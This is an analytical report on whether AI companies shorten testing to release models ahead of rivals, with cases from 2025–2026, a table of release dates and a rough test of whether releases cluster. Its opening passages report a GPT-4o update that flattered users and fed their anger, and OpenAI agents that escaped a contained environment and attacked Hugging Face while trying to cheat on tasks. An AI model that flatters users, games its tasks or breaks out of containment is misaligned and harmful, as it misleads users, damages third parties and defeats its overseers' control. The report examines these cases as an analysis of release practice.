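Serious faults have also occurred in releases that were not known to be rushed. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company later said that some testers had noticed something slightly wrong, but that it had relied on more favourable results from other tests and a user trial. Either more time or greater attention to the testers' concerns might have helped.

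In another case, the harm came before any release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on tasks OpenAI had set them. A later release would not have prevented this, and longer development and testing without better containment might have given the agents more opportunities.

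### Holding back while ahead

Anthropic has held back models at least twice when it seemed to be ahead. *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once its gap with the best public systems had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and won much of the attention that Anthropic might have had.

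Anthropic's experience in 2022 shows that a leader can wait, without rushing to stay ahead, and be overtaken. It also fits Anthropic's later written promise, under which a reason to wait disappears once the lead is lost. But Anthropic was then a small company with few customers, so it had less to lose than it would now.

The second model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access to selected organisations, including large technology firms, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

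Anthropic had a short lead in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, scored 162, though some of these scores rest on only a few tests. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI was about two weeks from releasing a model nearly as good.

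Anthropic gave up less than a company with a single product would have. It released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5 in June, so it still had new models to sell. A limited release may also suit a company that lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone. Moonshot, for example, had to pause new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded what it could serve. But Anthropic's stated reason is plausible, since it chose partners that could use the model for defence.

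The delay gave those partners about six months before an open-weight model came close: GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

A wave of serious software vulnerabilities also appeared in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. So six months was not enough to make software safe. Nobody can tell how much worse the autumn would have been if Mythos Preview had been available to everyone in April.

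A follower can also make a model safer without delaying it much. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The company offered the model through its own service on 23 October and released the weights 12 days later. Google similarly gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Even these short delays let a company watch a model in use while it can still withdraw the model.

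The closest case of a leader giving up time for safety is Anthropic's pause in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's index earlier that month and also led Artificial Analysis' index. The pause is too recent to show whether Anthropic would maintain it after a rival released something better.

AI companies have kept releasing new models despite calls for restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that within a day of Amodei's September essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had also endorsed slowing down. 佘 remarks that the companies nevertheless kept overtaking one another, with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Gemini 4 Argon in October. These releases don't show that the leaders were insincere, since Amodei, for one, had offered to slow down only together with others.

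### Do releases cluster?

If companies hurried to release before or just after each other, their release dates might cluster. The table lists major releases by three companies. Up to June 2026, the Anthropic and OpenAI columns include every release that set a new company record on Epoch AI's index. The other entries are leading models of the period, some of which have only approximate dates.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
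|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March |
| April–June 2025 | Opus 4, 22 May | o3, 16 April; o3-pro, 10 June | |
| July–September 2025 | Opus 4.1, 5 August; Sonnet 4.5, 29 September | GPT-5, 7 August | |
| October–December 2025 | Opus 4.5, 24 November | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October; GPT-5.2, 11 December | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November |
| January–March 2026 | Opus 4.6, 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February; GPT-5.4, 5 March | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February |
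| April–June 2026 | Opus 4.7, 16 April; Opus 4.8, 28 May; Fable 5, 9 June | GPT-5.5, 23 April | |
| July–September 2026 | Opus 5, July; Fable 5.1, 1 September; Opus 5.5, September | GPT-5.6 Sol, by mid-July; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, September | |
| October–November 2026 | Fable 5.2, by 11 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November | Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October; Gemini 4 Carbon, by early November |

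Anthropic and OpenAI released models two days apart in August 2025 and on the same day in February 2026. But both companies release models so often that some releases will coincide by chance.

Up to June 2026, four of Anthropic's nine releases came within ten days of one of OpenAI's eight. The ten days on either side of OpenAI's releases cover 168 of the 546 days in the period, or 31 per cent. If Anthropic had ignored OpenAI's dates, we would expect about 2.8 of its releases to fall within those days, and four or more would do so about 29 per cent of the time. The dates give little evidence that the two companies' releases cluster, though with so few releases this rough calculation could easily miss a moderate tendency.

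When six or more companies each release several models a year, a crowded fortnight is bound to happen eventually, and people looking back will notice it more than the quiet ones. Counting more companies makes the clusters look more impressive, as between 16 and 24 April 2026, when Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek all released new models.

Even if releases do cluster, that would not prove preemption. Companies that receive the same new generation of chips at about the same time may finish training at about the same time. They may aim to release at the same conferences or before the same holidays. They also adopt each other's methods, so one company's discovery can lead to several similar models a few months later. As with hospitals and scanners, dates alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes from fear of a rival.

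A company may also finish and test a model, then hold it until a competitor makes an announcement. The two releases would look like a race, although the second company had waited longer than it needed to. When two companies release on the same day, neither can have cut weeks of testing in response to the other's announcement, though either may have acted on earlier rumours.

### Records that would identify preemption

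The most useful record would be the release date a company had planned before it learned of a rival's move, because comparing it with the actual date would show whether the company had hurried. Testing records would have to show when each test began and ended, which model version the testers used, and which planned tests the company shortened or dropped. If a fault later caused harm, investigators could check whether a dropped test would have found it.

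A single early release is weak evidence that a company was reacting to rivals, because plans change for many reasons. Suppose a company plans 60 days of testing for every model. If it spends 58 days on average when no rival makes an announcement and 41 when one does, the 17-day difference suggests that rivals' announcements shorten testing. But rivals might be making announcements because they have heard that the company is about to release.

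Events with dates set long in advance avoid this problem. OpenAI's progress in testing doesn't affect the date of Google's annual conference, so if labs shortened their testing before many such conferences, that would be good evidence that a rival's plans were the cause. The reports about GPT-4o describe one example. To find out whether it was typical, researchers would need the same records for releases that attracted no complaints, and the outside auditors promised in the White House accord would be well placed to collect them.
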